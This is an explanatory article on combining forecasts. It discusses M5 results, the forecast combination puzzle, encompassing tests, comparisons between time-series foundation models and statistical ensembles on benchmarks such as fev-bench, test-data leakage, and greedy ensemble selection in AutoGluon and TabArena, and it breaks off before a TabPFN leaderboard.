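M5, held in 2020, used the sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. Teams forecast daily sales of each product in each store for 28 days, and the organizers also scored the totals by department, store, state and other groupings, for 42,840 series in all. They gave more weight to series with higher sales revenue. Unlike in M4, the series were related to each other, and teams also had data on prices, promotions and holidays.

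The main benchmark in M5 was a single method that forecast each product in each store with exponential smoothing and added up the results. It was the most accurate of the organizers' 24 benchmarks. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner had 22.4% less error than it did. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the benchmark. Another 257 would have if they had chosen the best of their own submissions, which they could not identify without the test results.

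The winner, YeonJun Im, trained 220 models with LightGBM, which builds ensembles of decision trees, and forecast each series with the simple average of six of them. The second entry averaged five LightGBM models per series before adjusting the result, and the third averaged 43 neural networks. All three entries used only machine learning and weighted their models equally. They were mostly post-hoc ensembles of one model trained on different data or in different ways, so they show what averaging similar models can do.

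Gains were largest where sales were easiest to predict. For total sales, the top 50 teams beat the benchmark by 40% on average. For single products, including products within one state or store, they beat it by about 3%. The 22.4% margin is an average over all levels, so it is a poor guide to how well the winner would forecast one product's unit sales at one store.

### Why fitted weights often lose to a simple average

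The formula for w* gives the best weight only if the forecaster knows a, b and c. Forecasters must usually estimate these from past errors, and simple averages have often beaten combinations with estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports the same pattern across more than fifty years of research.

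The main explanation is that the fitted weights are noisy. Since the error curve is a parabola, a weight raises the error above its minimum by its squared distance from w*, multiplied by the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. For the simple average, that distance is always the gap between w* and one half. For a fitted weight it is random, because the weight comes from a limited sample. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the fitted weight is independent of the forecasts and equals w* on average, its variance takes the place of the squared distance. Fitting then beats the simple average only when the weight's standard deviation is smaller than the gap between w* and one half.

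Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1.0 and 1.5, with a covariance of 0.2. Their simple average has an error variance of 0.725. The best weight for the weaker forecast is 0.38, which lowers the error variance to 0.695, a reduction of about 4%. If a forecaster estimates this weight by regression from n past cases with independent errors, the variance of the estimated weight is about 0.33/n. The forecaster then needs about 25 past cases for the weighted forecast to match the simple average.

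If the errors are instead 1.0 and 1.1, the best weight is 0.47, and the fitted weight needs more than 400 cases to match the average. Weighting forecasts of nearly equal accuracy gains little, so even a small estimation error cancels the gain. Combining ten forecasts requires nine estimated weights. Estimating nine weights loses about nine times as much accuracy as estimating one, relative to the best achievable error and for the same number of cases. A yearly series with 13 observations is too short to estimate nine weights.

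Forecasters usually estimate weights from the same data as the forecasts, and Claeskens and colleagues show that the resulting correlation between weights and forecasts can bias the combination even when every forecast is unbiased. The best weights can also change over time, for example when an economic shock makes one model less reliable, so weights fitted to past data may be out of date.

One remedy is to estimate fewer quantities. Smith and Wallis (2009) recommend ignoring the covariances and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. This avoids estimating the hardest quantities, but the weights then don't account for members that are near copies of each other. Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves the fitted weights part of the way toward equal weights. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* explains this as a compromise,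 since fitted weights use the data about the members but have estimation error, which equal weights avoid by ignoring that data.

The gap behind the forecast combination puzzle is often small. In a well-known example from Stock and Watson, Smith and Wallis found that the simple average's advantage was too small to matter in practice. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that when two combinations use the same members, random variation in the member models can swamp the effect of the weights, so a test has trouble telling the combinations apart.

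Even the early evidence was mixed. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the simple average. Yet *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* cites their study as an early example of the simple average's success.

### Learned ensembles on larger datasets

The largest recent comparison favors learned ensembles. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 ways of combining 11 forecasting models on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series. The models ranged from exponential smoothing to neural networks and included one pretrained model.

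To get validation data, they removed the last stretch of each series, trained the members on the rest and forecast the missing part. They did this for five successive stretches, fitted the combination rules on those forecasts and kept a final stretch for the test. The table gives average errors relative to the median of the 11 members' forecasts, so a value below 1 is better than the median. Range forecasts consist of nine quantiles, values that the outcome should stay below with given probabilities.

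| Rule | Error on ranges | Error on single values |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all members | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single member with the best validation score | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Weights set by each member's validation score | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Greedy selection: add members one at a time, with repeats allowed | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Linear model with fitted weights | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear model | 1.011 | 1.033 |
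| Multi-layer stacking: a learned ensemble of learned ensembles | 0.945 | 0.954 |

The median of the members matched or slightly beat the best single baseline chosen on validation data, without any fitting. Linear weights and greedy selection improved on the median by 2.5% to 5.3%. The nonlinear rules, which are flexible enough to overfit a small validation set, did worse than the median.

Some of these margins are slightly inflated. For every row except the last, Bosch and colleagues picked the best rule of its kind by average rank on the test results. They had 18 linear rules to choose from but only two simple averages, so the linear row had more chances to benefit from luck. Multi-layer stacking had no such advantage because there was only one version. It was the best of the compared rules on 20 of the 50 datasets for ranges, but it tended to do worse on the 11 datasets where the learned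 ensembles differed widely from each other.

Bosch and colleagues say their results contradict the puzzle, and note that the earlier evidence came from small datasets, statistical models and forecasts of single values. The arithmetic above suggests that the two findings are compatible. Bosch and colleagues kept only series at least eight times as long as the forecast period, which would exclude M4's shortest yearly series, and a combination rule can use the same weights for every series in a dataset. Both provide far more cases for estimating the weights. The models in their ensembles also came from very different families, so the best weights were probably further from equal.

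Even with more data, fitted weights can do worse than a simple mean. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) compares several rules on the M5 data. For total sales, a stacking model had an error of 0.228, compared with 0.133 for the simple mean of the same forecasts, and it also did worse than the mean at the next four levels of detail. The study's proposed method fits weights too, but limits how far the data can move them. Its error for total sales was 0.123, and it beat the simple mean at all five levels.

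A benchmark ensemble can be small. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) tested simple averages of up to ten models on M5 and a second retail dataset, and found that two or three models were often enough for nearly the best accuracy. Larger ensembles take much more compute and labor, because someone has to train and maintain every member. However, researchers who have already run the baselines for their results table can average the forecasts with almost no extra work.

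### Testing whether a new model adds anything

A new model can lose to an ensemble and still be worth adding to it. In 1986, Chong and Hendry proposed a way to check this, called forecast encompassing. In *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998), one forecast encompasses another if the best combination of the two gives all the weight to the first. The second then adds no useful information.

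In the first section's example, the simple average of baselines A and B had an error of 0.6 and the new model had 0.8. The formula for w* gives the best weight for the new model when a forecaster combines it with that average:

w* = (0.6 − c) / (1.4 − 2c)

Here c is the covariance between the new model's errors and the average's. If c = 0.4, the new model's best weight is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and the error falls by 11%, from 0.6 to 0.533. The forecaster doesn't need to fit this weight, because a simple average of A, B and the new model gives each of them one third. If c = 0.6, the best weight is zero, and the average encompasses the new model. A simple average of all three would have an error of 0.622, slightly worse than leaving the new model out.

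The new model improves on A and B by the same amount in both cases, so a table that lists only each model's error would be identical whether or not the new model is useful.

Since w* is zero exactly when a = c, an encompassing test checks whether a − c is zero. For each test case, it calculates e₁ · (e₁ − e₂), where e₁ is the error of the existing forecast and e₂ is the error of the new one. This product equals a − c on average, so the test checks whether its mean over all cases is further from zero than chance would explain. Harvey and colleagues developed this version because the usual regression test can be misleading when errors don't follow a normal distribution.

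Researchers more often report a test of equal accuracy, such as Diebold and Mariano's (1995). With squared errors, it calculates e₁² − e₂² for each case, and the mean of these differences is a − b. The covariance c does not affect this mean, so the test can show which forecast is more accurate but not whether adding the less accurate one would help. The documentation for macroforecast, a forecasting software package, recommends the two tests for these separate purposes.

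The next table shows how they differ when the example has 200 test cases with independent, normally distributed errors. Each test divides the mean by its standard error, and a ratio above about 2 usually counts as significant.

| Error covariance c | Best weight on the new model | Error of the best combination | Typical size of the equal-accuracy statistic | Typical size of the encompassing statistic |
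|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.440 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.533 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 3.8 | 0 |

In every row, the equal-accuracy test would typically show that the new model is significantly worse than the average. In the first two rows, the encompassing test would also show that adding the new model improves the average. Both results are correct. Real forecast errors often depend on each other, for example when two forecasts cover overlapping periods, and both tests then need a larger standard error.

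Encompassing must be tested in each direction separately, because a new model can add information to the average without making the average redundant. Suppose the new model has an error of 0.5, the average has an error of 0.6, and the covariance of their errors is 0.3. The best combination gives the average a weight of 0.4 and has an error of 0.42, so a forecaster who discards the average loses accuracy even though the new model is better on its own. For the new model to replace the average completely, the covariance would have to be 0.5, equal to the new model's own error.

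A significant encompassing test also does not guarantee a gain in practice, because forecasters have to choose the weight before seeing the outcomes. If c = 0.55 in the original example, the best weight on the new model is 1/6 and the error falls only from 0.6 to 0.592. With enough cases the test would detect this improvement, but errors in a weight fitted on a short validation period could easily cancel it.

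## Neural time-series models against combined statistical methods

Machine learning methods lost to a simple average of statistical methods in M4 and won in M5, but the best entries in both competitions relied on averaging. Researchers who test a new neural forecasting model often use averaging on only one side of the comparison. Two disputes, one over data from an older M competition and one over Amazon's Chronos model, show how much this affects the result.

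### Two hundred neural networks against two statistical methods

In 2018, Makridakis and co-authors compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. The statistical methods were more accurate. Critics objected that the study had left out recent advances in deep learning. In response, *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) added four kinds of deep neural network from GluonTS, Amazon's open-source forecasting toolkit, and trained each kind on all the series at once.

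The neural ensemble's forecast was the median of forecasts from 200 networks, 50 of each of four kinds, trained from different random starting points. The main comparison was with a statistical ensemble that averaged the forecasts of ARIMA and ETS. ARIMA predicts a value from recent values and recent errors, and ETS picks among versions of exponential smoothing.

| Method | Models averaged | sMAPE | MASE | Minutes to train and forecast |
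|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1 | 11.98 | 0.91 | 44 |
| ETS | 1 | 11.17 | 0.90 | 34 |
| Statistical ensemble | 2 | 10.97 | 0.88 | 78 |
| DeepAR | 50 | 11.25 | 0.93 | 9,064 |
| Feed-forward network | 50 | 11.51 | 0.91 | 1,370 |
| Transformer | 50 | 11.36 | 0.96 | 1,374 |
| WaveNet | 50 | 11.51 | 0.97 | 8,872 |
| All four kinds of network | 200 | 10.41 | 0.86 | 20,680 |

Makridakis and colleagues combined 200 neural networks of different kinds into an ensemble, which had a 5.1% lower sMAPE and a 2.3% lower MASE than the statistical ensemble. The networks needed more than 14 days of computing, compared with 78 minutes for the statistical ensemble, and tuning them had taken another 7,289 hours. They had an advantage only when different kinds were combined, since ETS alone had a lower sMAPE than any one kind of network, even though the result for each kind came from a post-hoc ensemble of 50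 copies.

The networks' advantage also depended on how far ahead the forecasts were. Their sMAPE was 8.1% higher than the statistical ensemble's one month ahead and 8.4% lower 18 months ahead. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the training goal was responsible. Statistical software usually chooses settings that minimize the error one step ahead, while the networks were trained to forecast all 18 months together. To test this, they fitted Holt's method both ways on the same series. Fitting it to all 18 months made it worse at short range and better at long range. Part of the networks' long-range gain may therefore come from fitting to all 18 months, which is also possible with statistical methods but was not done for the study's statistical ensemble.

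On all 3,003 series in M3, which also include yearly and quarterly data, the networks' sMAPE was 5.9% lower than the statistical ensemble's (12.27 against 13.04). Two single statistical methods in the same results table also beat the ensemble. EXP scored 12.71 and the dynamic optimized theta method scored 12.90. The networks' lead over EXP is only 3.5%, though this comparison slightly favors the statistical side because EXP was picked after the fact as the best single statistical method. But since both methods beat the ensemble, it isn't the strongest rival one could build from statistical methods, and adding either of them to it would probably have helped.

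Makridakis and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had compared four kinds of network with only two statistical methods, so they also tested the networks two kinds at a time. Every pair beat the statistical ensemble, by 0.4% to 6.1%. Each pair still contained 100 trained networks, so this test matched the number of methods but not the amount of averaging. They also found that about 75 networks gave nearly the same accuracy as 200, with roughly a third of the computation.

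### Chronos and the Statistical Ensemble

Nixtla, a forecasting software company, answered the M3 study by averaging several statistical methods, and it used the same approach against Chronos, Amazon's next neural model, released in 2024. Chronos is a foundation model. Its developers pretrained it on many datasets so that users can apply it to new series with little further training, or with none, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Like a language model, Chronos turns its input, the values of a series, into tokens and predicts the tokens that come next. It repeats this to produce a sample of possible futures.

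Chronos had beaten classical methods one at a time. Nixtla's *A Statistical Ensemble of traditional methods is 10% more accurate* compared it with four of them combined:

- AutoARIMA, which chooses the form of an ARIMA model automatically.
- AutoETS, which does the same for exponential smoothing.
- AutoCES, a variant called complex exponential smoothing that does not separate a series into level and trend.
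- DynamicOptimizedTheta, the theta method from the M3 results table, which blends a long-run trend line with exponential smoothing.

Nixtla compared Chronos with a statistical ensemble that uses the same method as Petropoulos and Svetunkov's sixth-placed M4 entry, which Nixtla cites. The test covered more than 50,000 series from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism dataset, and Nixtla says Chronos had not trained on any of them. Nixtla reported that the ensemble was 10% better than Chronos on MASE, 11% better on sMAPE, and 10% better on CRPS, which measures the error of probabilistic forecasts. It also reported that the ensemble ran five times faster than Chronos, whose largest version has 710 million parameters.

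The accuracy result covers a narrow kind of data. Nixtla's script lists only yearly, quarterly and monthly series, along with a small M3 group labelled "other". The 47,000 yearly and quarterly series from M4 make up about nine tenths of the total. These series are short and have simple seasonal patterns, which suits classical methods. The ensemble was also already known for its M4 results, so choosing it for a test of mostly M4 series gave it a small advantage from hindsight.

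Two details of the code probably made Chronos look worse than it was. Before passing a series to Chronos, the script converts it to bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a sales figure of 10,345 becomes 10,368. This rounding error of up to 0.4% matters little for a noisy series, but it can matter for a smooth one where a good forecast misses by about 1%. The script also drew only 20 sample futures per series, as Chronos's instructions suggested at the time, so its estimates of unlikely outcomes were rough.

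For the speed comparison, Nixtla ran the ensemble on a server with 96 virtual processors, and Chronos on one with 16 virtual processors and a single NVIDIA A10G graphics chip. The script gave Chronos eight series at a time, although the default for the function it called was 32. Larger batches usually make better use of a graphics chip, so a fairer test would probably have shown a smaller gap.

Nixtla also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells TimeGPT, which Nixtla's *Automatic Model Selection with StatsForecast for Time Series Forecasting* describes as the company's foundation model, and it maintains StatsForecast, the open-source library that supplies these statistical methods. The ensemble's win was also awkward for Nixtla because it raised the question of whether TimeGPT would beat the same ensemble. In a test Nixtla published in May 2026, TimeGPT forecast the daily traffic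 of 145,063 Wikipedia articles in 6.6 minutes and beat what the company called "a strong statistical baseline" by more than 8 sMAPE points.

In an earlier comparison between the two companies' products on the M5 data, fedegarzar reported on Reddit that a statistical ensemble had an error of 0.669 and cost $1.20 to run, while the commercial service Amazon Forecast had an error of 1.617 and cost $803.53. The service's methods include ARIMA and ETS, according to Nixtla's own write-up. Since it could choose those methods and still had 2.4 times the error of an average of similar ones, it was probably set up badly for the task, so the result is weak evidence about neural forecasting.

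Amazon's developers have since replaced Chronos with Chronos-Bolt. AWS's *Fast and accurate zero-shot forecasting with Chronos-Bolt and AutoGluon* reports that the base version of Chronos-Bolt is more accurate than the largest Chronos and more than 600 times faster. If Nixtla was right that the ensemble ran five times faster than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt would be over a hundred times faster than the ensemble on the same data. Several of Chronos's developers also included the four-method ensemble in their own benchmark, fev-bench.

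### Under-tuned and un-averaged baselines

Bergmeir (2024) argued in the article *LLMs and Foundational Models* that LLMs and foundational models for forecasting were not yet as good as hoped. In a talk the same year, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Bergmeir said that common evaluation practices were often inadequate and hid the models' limitations. The statistician Rob Hyndman summarizes Bergmeir's article as finding that papers often implement the statistical benchmarks poorly, select them narrowly, or leave them out.

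Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, says the biggest problem in the literature is that papers compare new models with "under-tuned or de-ensembled versions of classical methods" and then claim the new models are better. Hyndman suggests asking what the statistical benchmarks were, how the researchers tuned them, and whether the benchmarks included the averaging and cross-validation that made them strong. The last question is the most relevant here, because a table that lists AutoARIMA and AutoETS only in separate rows leaves out the strong baseline that combines them.

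Hyndman thinks foundation models mainly change how organizations work, because a company can forecast a new dataset without building and maintaining a model for every series. Hyndman's criticism is that these models have not been shown to be more accurate in general, and that even a real gain may not justify the cost of running them and the dependence on a vendor. This is not a claim that the models are inaccurate.

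Some benchmark designers have tried to tune competing models more consistently. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 forecasting models on new datasets and used the same automatic search to choose settings for every model that has them. On tasks with a single series and no extra information, the foundation model TiRex had a lower MASE than its rival in 75.1% of pairings. ARIMA and exponential smoothing each did so in about 42% and ranked 36th and 37th.

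Automatic tuning does not guarantee a good implementation, however. On TempusBench, the theta method came 52nd with 21.9%, below Seasonal Naive, a rule that repeats the last season's values. The same family of methods beat that rule on fev-bench, and a theta method was among the strongest entries in M3. Sundial, a neural foundation model, also did much worse on TempusBench, where it won about 3% of its pairings, compared with about half on fev-bench. Differences between the datasets could explain some of this, but gaps that large seem more likely to come from faults in how TempusBench runs the two models.

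TempusBench also has no combination of classical methods among its 53 models, so Goktas and colleagues addressed the under-tuning that Hyndman describes but not the lack of averaged forecasts.

### fev-bench and the size of the lead

Two collections now dominate general testing of time-series foundation models. GIFT-Eval, released in 2024, has 97 tasks built from 55 datasets. Goktas and colleagues note that Seasonal Naive, one of its baselines, scores better there than five open-source foundation models. The other collection, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. In 46 of them, models can use covariates, which are related facts such as prices, promotions or the weather. Its statistical baselines are AutoARIMA, AutoETS, AutoTheta, three naive rules, and the four-method ensemble.

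Shchur and colleagues divide each model's error on each task by Seasonal Naive's, take the geometric mean of these ratios, and subtract it from one to get the model's score. A score of 0.20 means that the model's error is typically 20% lower than Seasonal Naive's. With a geometric mean, a task where a model halves the error cancels out one where it doubles the error. Dividing one model's geometric mean by another's gives the first model's typical error relative to the second's, which is how the table compares the foundation models with the ensemble.

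| Model | Error below Seasonal Naive, ranges | Error below Seasonal Naive, single values | Error below statistical ensemble, ranges | Error below statistical ensemble, single values | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 34% | 23% | 0.8 |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% | 28% | 16% | 0.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% | 27% | 17% | 1.9 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9% | 26.5% | 23% | 12% | 0.3 |
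| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 16.4% | – | – | 146.9 |

The ensemble that beat the original Chronos by about 10% now loses to Chronos-2 by 23% on single values and by 34% on ranges. It is also about 180 times slower. It ran on a server with 16 virtual processors, while the foundation models ran on the same type of graphics chip that Nixtla had used. Even if Nixtla's 96 processors had made the ensemble six times faster, Chronos-2 would still have been about 30 times faster than the ensemble. The ensemble is slower partly because many series in fev-bench have thousands of values, whereas most of Nixtla's were short, so fitting four models to each was quick.

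Several choices in the benchmark count against the ensemble, though most of them are small:

- It ran out of time on four tasks, and Shchur and colleagues gave it Seasonal Naive's score on those. On the other 96 tasks, its error on ranges was 21.5% below Seasonal Naive's instead of 20.7%.
- To save time, they let the statistical methods use only the last 1,000 values of each series and seasonal cycles of up to 200 steps. A day has 288 steps in five-minute data and 1,440 in one-minute data, so the ensemble could not model a daily cycle in 13 of the 100 tasks.
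- High-frequency data are common in the benchmark. When Shchur and colleagues gave each frequency group equal weight, the ensemble's error on ranges was 23.2% below Seasonal Naive's, and the average share of rivals it beat per task rose from 45.5% to 52.7%. Chronos-2's error was still 44.1% below Seasonal Naive's.

AutoETS also made the ensemble's range forecasts worse. Its error on ranges was 26.8% higher than Seasonal Naive's, and AutoARIMA alone was slightly better than the ensemble (21.3% below Seasonal Naive, against 20.7%). On single values, where AutoETS did better, the ensemble beat all its members. A user could have noticed the problem on validation data and dropped AutoETS from the range forecasts. The ensemble therefore does test a known method, but stronger combinations of fev-bench's baselines may exist. The benchmark also includes two tree-based methods and three neural networks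 trained separately for each task, but no entry combines these with the statistical methods. Bosch and colleagues found that combinations of this kind beat a plain median of their members.

Chronos-2 also used information that the ensemble lacked. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, its range forecasts had 47.0% less error than Seasonal Naive's with the covariates and 40.9% less without them. This implies that without covariates its overall error reduction would fall from 47.3% to about 45%. It would still be 30% ahead of the ensemble, but its lead over TiRex would halve, from about 8% to 4%. TempusBench shows a similar pattern. Chronos-2 ranks first when covariates are available, but on single series without them it ranks fifth and TiRex ranks first.

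Shchur, Ansari and most of their co-authors worked at Amazon, and they made both the benchmark and the model that tops it, which could bias the comparison. They reduced this concern by publishing the code and the results for every task. They also tested the ranking on random sets of tasks drawn from the benchmark, with repeats allowed. Chronos-2 kept its lead over each rival, but the order of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 did not hold up. The gap between the leading foundation models and the statistical ensemble is too large for any of the problems above to explain, although it would be smaller on yearly and quarterly data like Nixtla's.

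### Averaging the foundation models themselves

The strongest ensemble a forecaster could build today would probably consist of foundation models. They take seconds to run and need no training, so averaging three of them takes far less time than averaging four statistical methods. None of the 21 models in fev-bench's results is an average of foundation models, so the benchmark cannot show whether Chronos-2 would beat one.

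The published scores do show how much averaging would have to reduce error to match Chronos-2. The error measure for range forecasts is convex, so an average never has a higher error than its members' mean error, as with squared error. Relative to Seasonal Naive, the error was 0.527 for Chronos-2, 0.574 for TiRex and 0.578 for TimesFM-2.5. To match Chronos-2, an average of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 would have to reduce their mean error by about 8.5%. An average of Chronos-2 and TiRex would need a reduction of only about 4.3%.

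In the M3 study, pairing two kinds of neural network reduced their mean sMAPE by 4% to 7%, and pairing ARIMA with ETS reduced it by 4.4%. If foundation models' forecasts differ from each other about as much, Chronos-2 would beat the averaged forecasts of its two closest rivals, but adding TiRex to Chronos-2 would usually help. Only a test on the actual forecasts can settle this, because the error measures are different. Developers also train foundation models on many of the same public datasets, so the models may make more similar errors.

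The companies that sell these models already combine them. Nixtla demonstrates taking the median of two versions of TimeGPT, and the AWS page on Chronos-Bolt recommends combining it with statistical models "to maximize accuracy". That advice implies that a statistical method can be less accurate than a foundation model and still improve its forecasts when the two are combined. An encompassing test checks for this.

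Some people may object to ranking ensembles beside single models because anyone can average the top three entries on a leaderboard, and each new model would allow several new combinations. Near-identical ensembles could fill the top places and make it hard to see which single model had improved. The scoring rule can make this worse. Fev-bench's average win rate is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, so each added entry changes every model's score. In TempusBench, 11 of the 53 entries are versions of Chronos, so comparisons with that one family make up about a fifth of a rival's win rate.

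Leaving ensembles out is worse, because readers can't tell whether a new model is better than what users could already have. Leaderboard organizers can list ensembles in the same table if they mark them, name their members and report their total run time. They can also rank single models separately and report error relative to a fixed baseline, which new entries don't affect. To stop near-copies from crowding the table, the organizers could build one or two reference ensembles by a fixed rule, such as taking the median forecast of the three earlier models that did best on validation data. They would need each model's stored forecasts to do this.

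### Test data that the models have already seen

A foundation model may have trained on the data that a benchmark uses to test it. Hyndman cites a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues that examined 401 datasets used across 22 published time-series foundation models. Only 6% of them, about 24, were not in the pretraining or fine-tuning data of any of the models.

This leakage favors the foundation models. ARIMA and ETS fit each series using only the values before the forecast date, so the test values cannot affect their forecasts. A foundation model's training data may include the test values, which directly inflates its score. If the training data include only the earlier part of the series, which classical methods also use, the score is still not evidence of how the model would perform on a series outside its training data.

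The 6% figure counts a dataset as used if any of the 22 models trained on it, so it does not mean that any one model has seen 94% of the datasets. Developers reported far less overlap per model to fev-bench: none for Chronos-2, 1% of tasks for TiRex, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for Moirai-2.0. The figure does apply to an ensemble of all 22 models, since leakage in any member affects the average. Forecasters who combine foundation models therefore have fewer clean datasets to test on than those who use one.

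Benchmarks mostly rely on developers to report overlap between their pretraining data and the test data. GIFT-Eval asks them to disclose their pretraining data and flags the affected results. Fev-bench replaces a model's scores on the affected tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, the best fully zero-shot model without covariates when the benchmark came out. This removes the benefit of leakage, but it lowers the score of a model that would have beaten Chronos-Bolt without leakage and raises the score of one that would have lost. When Shchur and colleagues instead dropped ten affected tasks, and left out Moirai-2.0 because its overlap was too large, the order of the other models did not change. TimesFM-2.5's error on range forecasts went from 42.2% to 43.0% below Seasonal Naive's, almost level with TiRex's.

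Goktas and colleagues say that every foundation model assessed by GIFT-Eval except Moirai-2.0 had test data in its training set, but on fev-bench Moirai-2.0 has by far the most overlap between training and test data. Both can be true, because a developer may keep one benchmark's data out of training and not another's. Fev-bench also doesn't count a dataset as overlap if the model trained on it at a different frequency, such as on daily totals of hourly data. Omissions from developers' reports are also hard to check.

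Leakage can occur even when the training data contains none of the test series because, as Hyndman points out, different series respond to the same events. For example, if a benchmark tests forecasts of restaurant visits from March 2020, a model trained on airline and hotel data through 2021 has already learned how a pandemic affects demand, while an ARIMA model fitted to data up to February 2020 has not. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that zero-shot performance depends strongly on the domains a model trained on, so related data can affect results even without overlap.

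New datasets reduce leakage for a while. Goktas and colleagues collected 73 datasets that they say no open-source foundation model had trained on, and the leading foundation models still beat individually tuned classical methods on them by a wide margin. Direct leakage therefore cannot explain the whole advantage. But developers can train on the datasets once they are public, and new datasets that include older events still allow indirect leakage.

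Prospective evaluation closes both routes, because nobody can train on values that do not exist yet. Shchur and colleagues agree but consider it a complement to fev-bench, since developers who are still building a model would have to wait months for each result. They also object that contests with hidden test data must limit how often teams submit and don't let developers see which series their model got wrong. Hyndman advises organizations to test on their own data, moving the forecast date forward step by step and scoring each forecast against what happened next. A company's private sales records are unlikely to be in anyone's pretraining data, and the company can also run the four-method ensemble on them.

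## Tabular data: TabPFN, AutoGluon and the TabArena benchmark

Forecasting benchmarks seldom include a strong ensemble, and fev-bench has none made from the foundation models it evaluates. In contrast, TabArena, the main benchmark for tabular prediction, uses an automatically built ensemble as its reference. It also stores every model's predictions, so anyone can build other ensembles.

Tabular data are the contents of a spreadsheet or database table. Each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a fact about it, such as age. One column is the target to predict. The task is called classification if the target is a category, such as whether a borrower will default, and regression if it is a number, such as the price of a house.

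Gradient-boosted decision trees have been the standard method for tabular data for years. A decision tree sorts cases into groups using yes-or-no questions about the columns and gives each group a prediction. Boosting starts with a rough prediction, then repeatedly fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds part of that tree's output to the prediction. The final model is a sum of trees, whereas a random forest averages trees grown separately. The best-known programs are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

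AutoGluon, free software that began at Amazon, combines different kinds of models. The user supplies a table, names the target column and sets a time limit. AutoGluon then trains a preset list of models, including boosted trees and neural networks, and combines their predictions using weights fitted on validation data.

### How greedy selection sets the weights

AutoGluon finds those weights with a method that Caruana and colleagues published in 2004, called greedy ensemble selection. Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*, describe a version with AutoGluon's default of 50 rounds:

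1. Train all the candidate models and collect their predictions for validation rows that they did not train on.
2. Put the candidate with the best validation score into the ensemble.
3. Try adding each candidate in turn, including those already chosen, and score the resulting average on the validation rows. Keep the addition that gives the best score.
4. Repeat step 3 until the ensemble has 50 picks. A model's weight is the number of times it was picked, divided by 50.

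Suppose models A, B and C have validation mean squared errors of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. The errors of A and B are strongly correlated, with a covariance of 1.0, while C's errors are uncorrelated with those of A and B. The table gives the ensemble's error after each possible addition.

| Round | Add A | Add B | Add C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 2.000 | A |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.750 | C |
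| 3 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 1.000 | A |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.750 | A |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.680 | C |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.750 | A |

After six rounds, A has two thirds of the weight and C has one third, which are the best possible weights here. B is the second-best model but never enters the ensemble, because A encompasses it. C is the worst model but is included because its errors are independent of A's.

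The method takes little compute once the models are trained, because each round only averages stored predictions. A model can be picked more than once, so the weights can be unequal, but they can't be negative. The method's weakness is that it relies on validation scores, so a model gets too much weight if it predicts better on the validation data than it will on new data.

### Three scores for every model

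*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 of 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks. It excluded duplicates, datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, images and other non-tabular data stored as tables, and datasets where a random train-test split would be unrealistic, for example because the task is to predict later cases from earlier ones. Only one of the earlier benchmarks had studied ensembles of a single model's configurations, and only two had published predictions.

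They then ran 16 models, three of them pretrained, and gave most of them three scores on each dataset:

- The default score uses the model's standard settings.
- The tuned score uses whichever configuration did best on validation data, out of the default and 200 random ones. A configuration is a choice of settings, such as the number and depth of the trees.
- The tuned and ensembled score applies greedy selection to all of the model's configurations, which makes it a post-hoc ensemble of one model.

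For validation, the benchmark trains eight copies of each configuration. Each copy trains on seven eighths of the training rows and predicts the remaining eighth, so every training row gets a prediction from a copy that wasn't trained on it. On the test rows, the benchmark averages the eight copies' predictions, so even a default score is usually the score of a small ensemble. Pretrained models are the exception, because their developers recommend giving one model all the training rows.

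Erickson and colleagues also included a reference that a practitioner could easily match, AutoGluon 1.3 with four hours of training. They ranked everything by Elo, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one entry beats the other:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model with an Elo rating 100 points above another's wins about 64% of the time, and one 400 points above wins about 91% of the time. The rating of a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. Elo ratings don't depend on the size of each win, so a model that is slightly better on nearly every dataset can get a very high rating.

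CatBoost came first among the tuned models. With post-hoc ensembling, the neural networks TabM and RealMLP moved ahead of it, as did LightGBM. A benchmark that stopped after tuning would therefore have ranked a different model first.

A later leaderboard, from Prior Labs' report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), shows how much each step adds:

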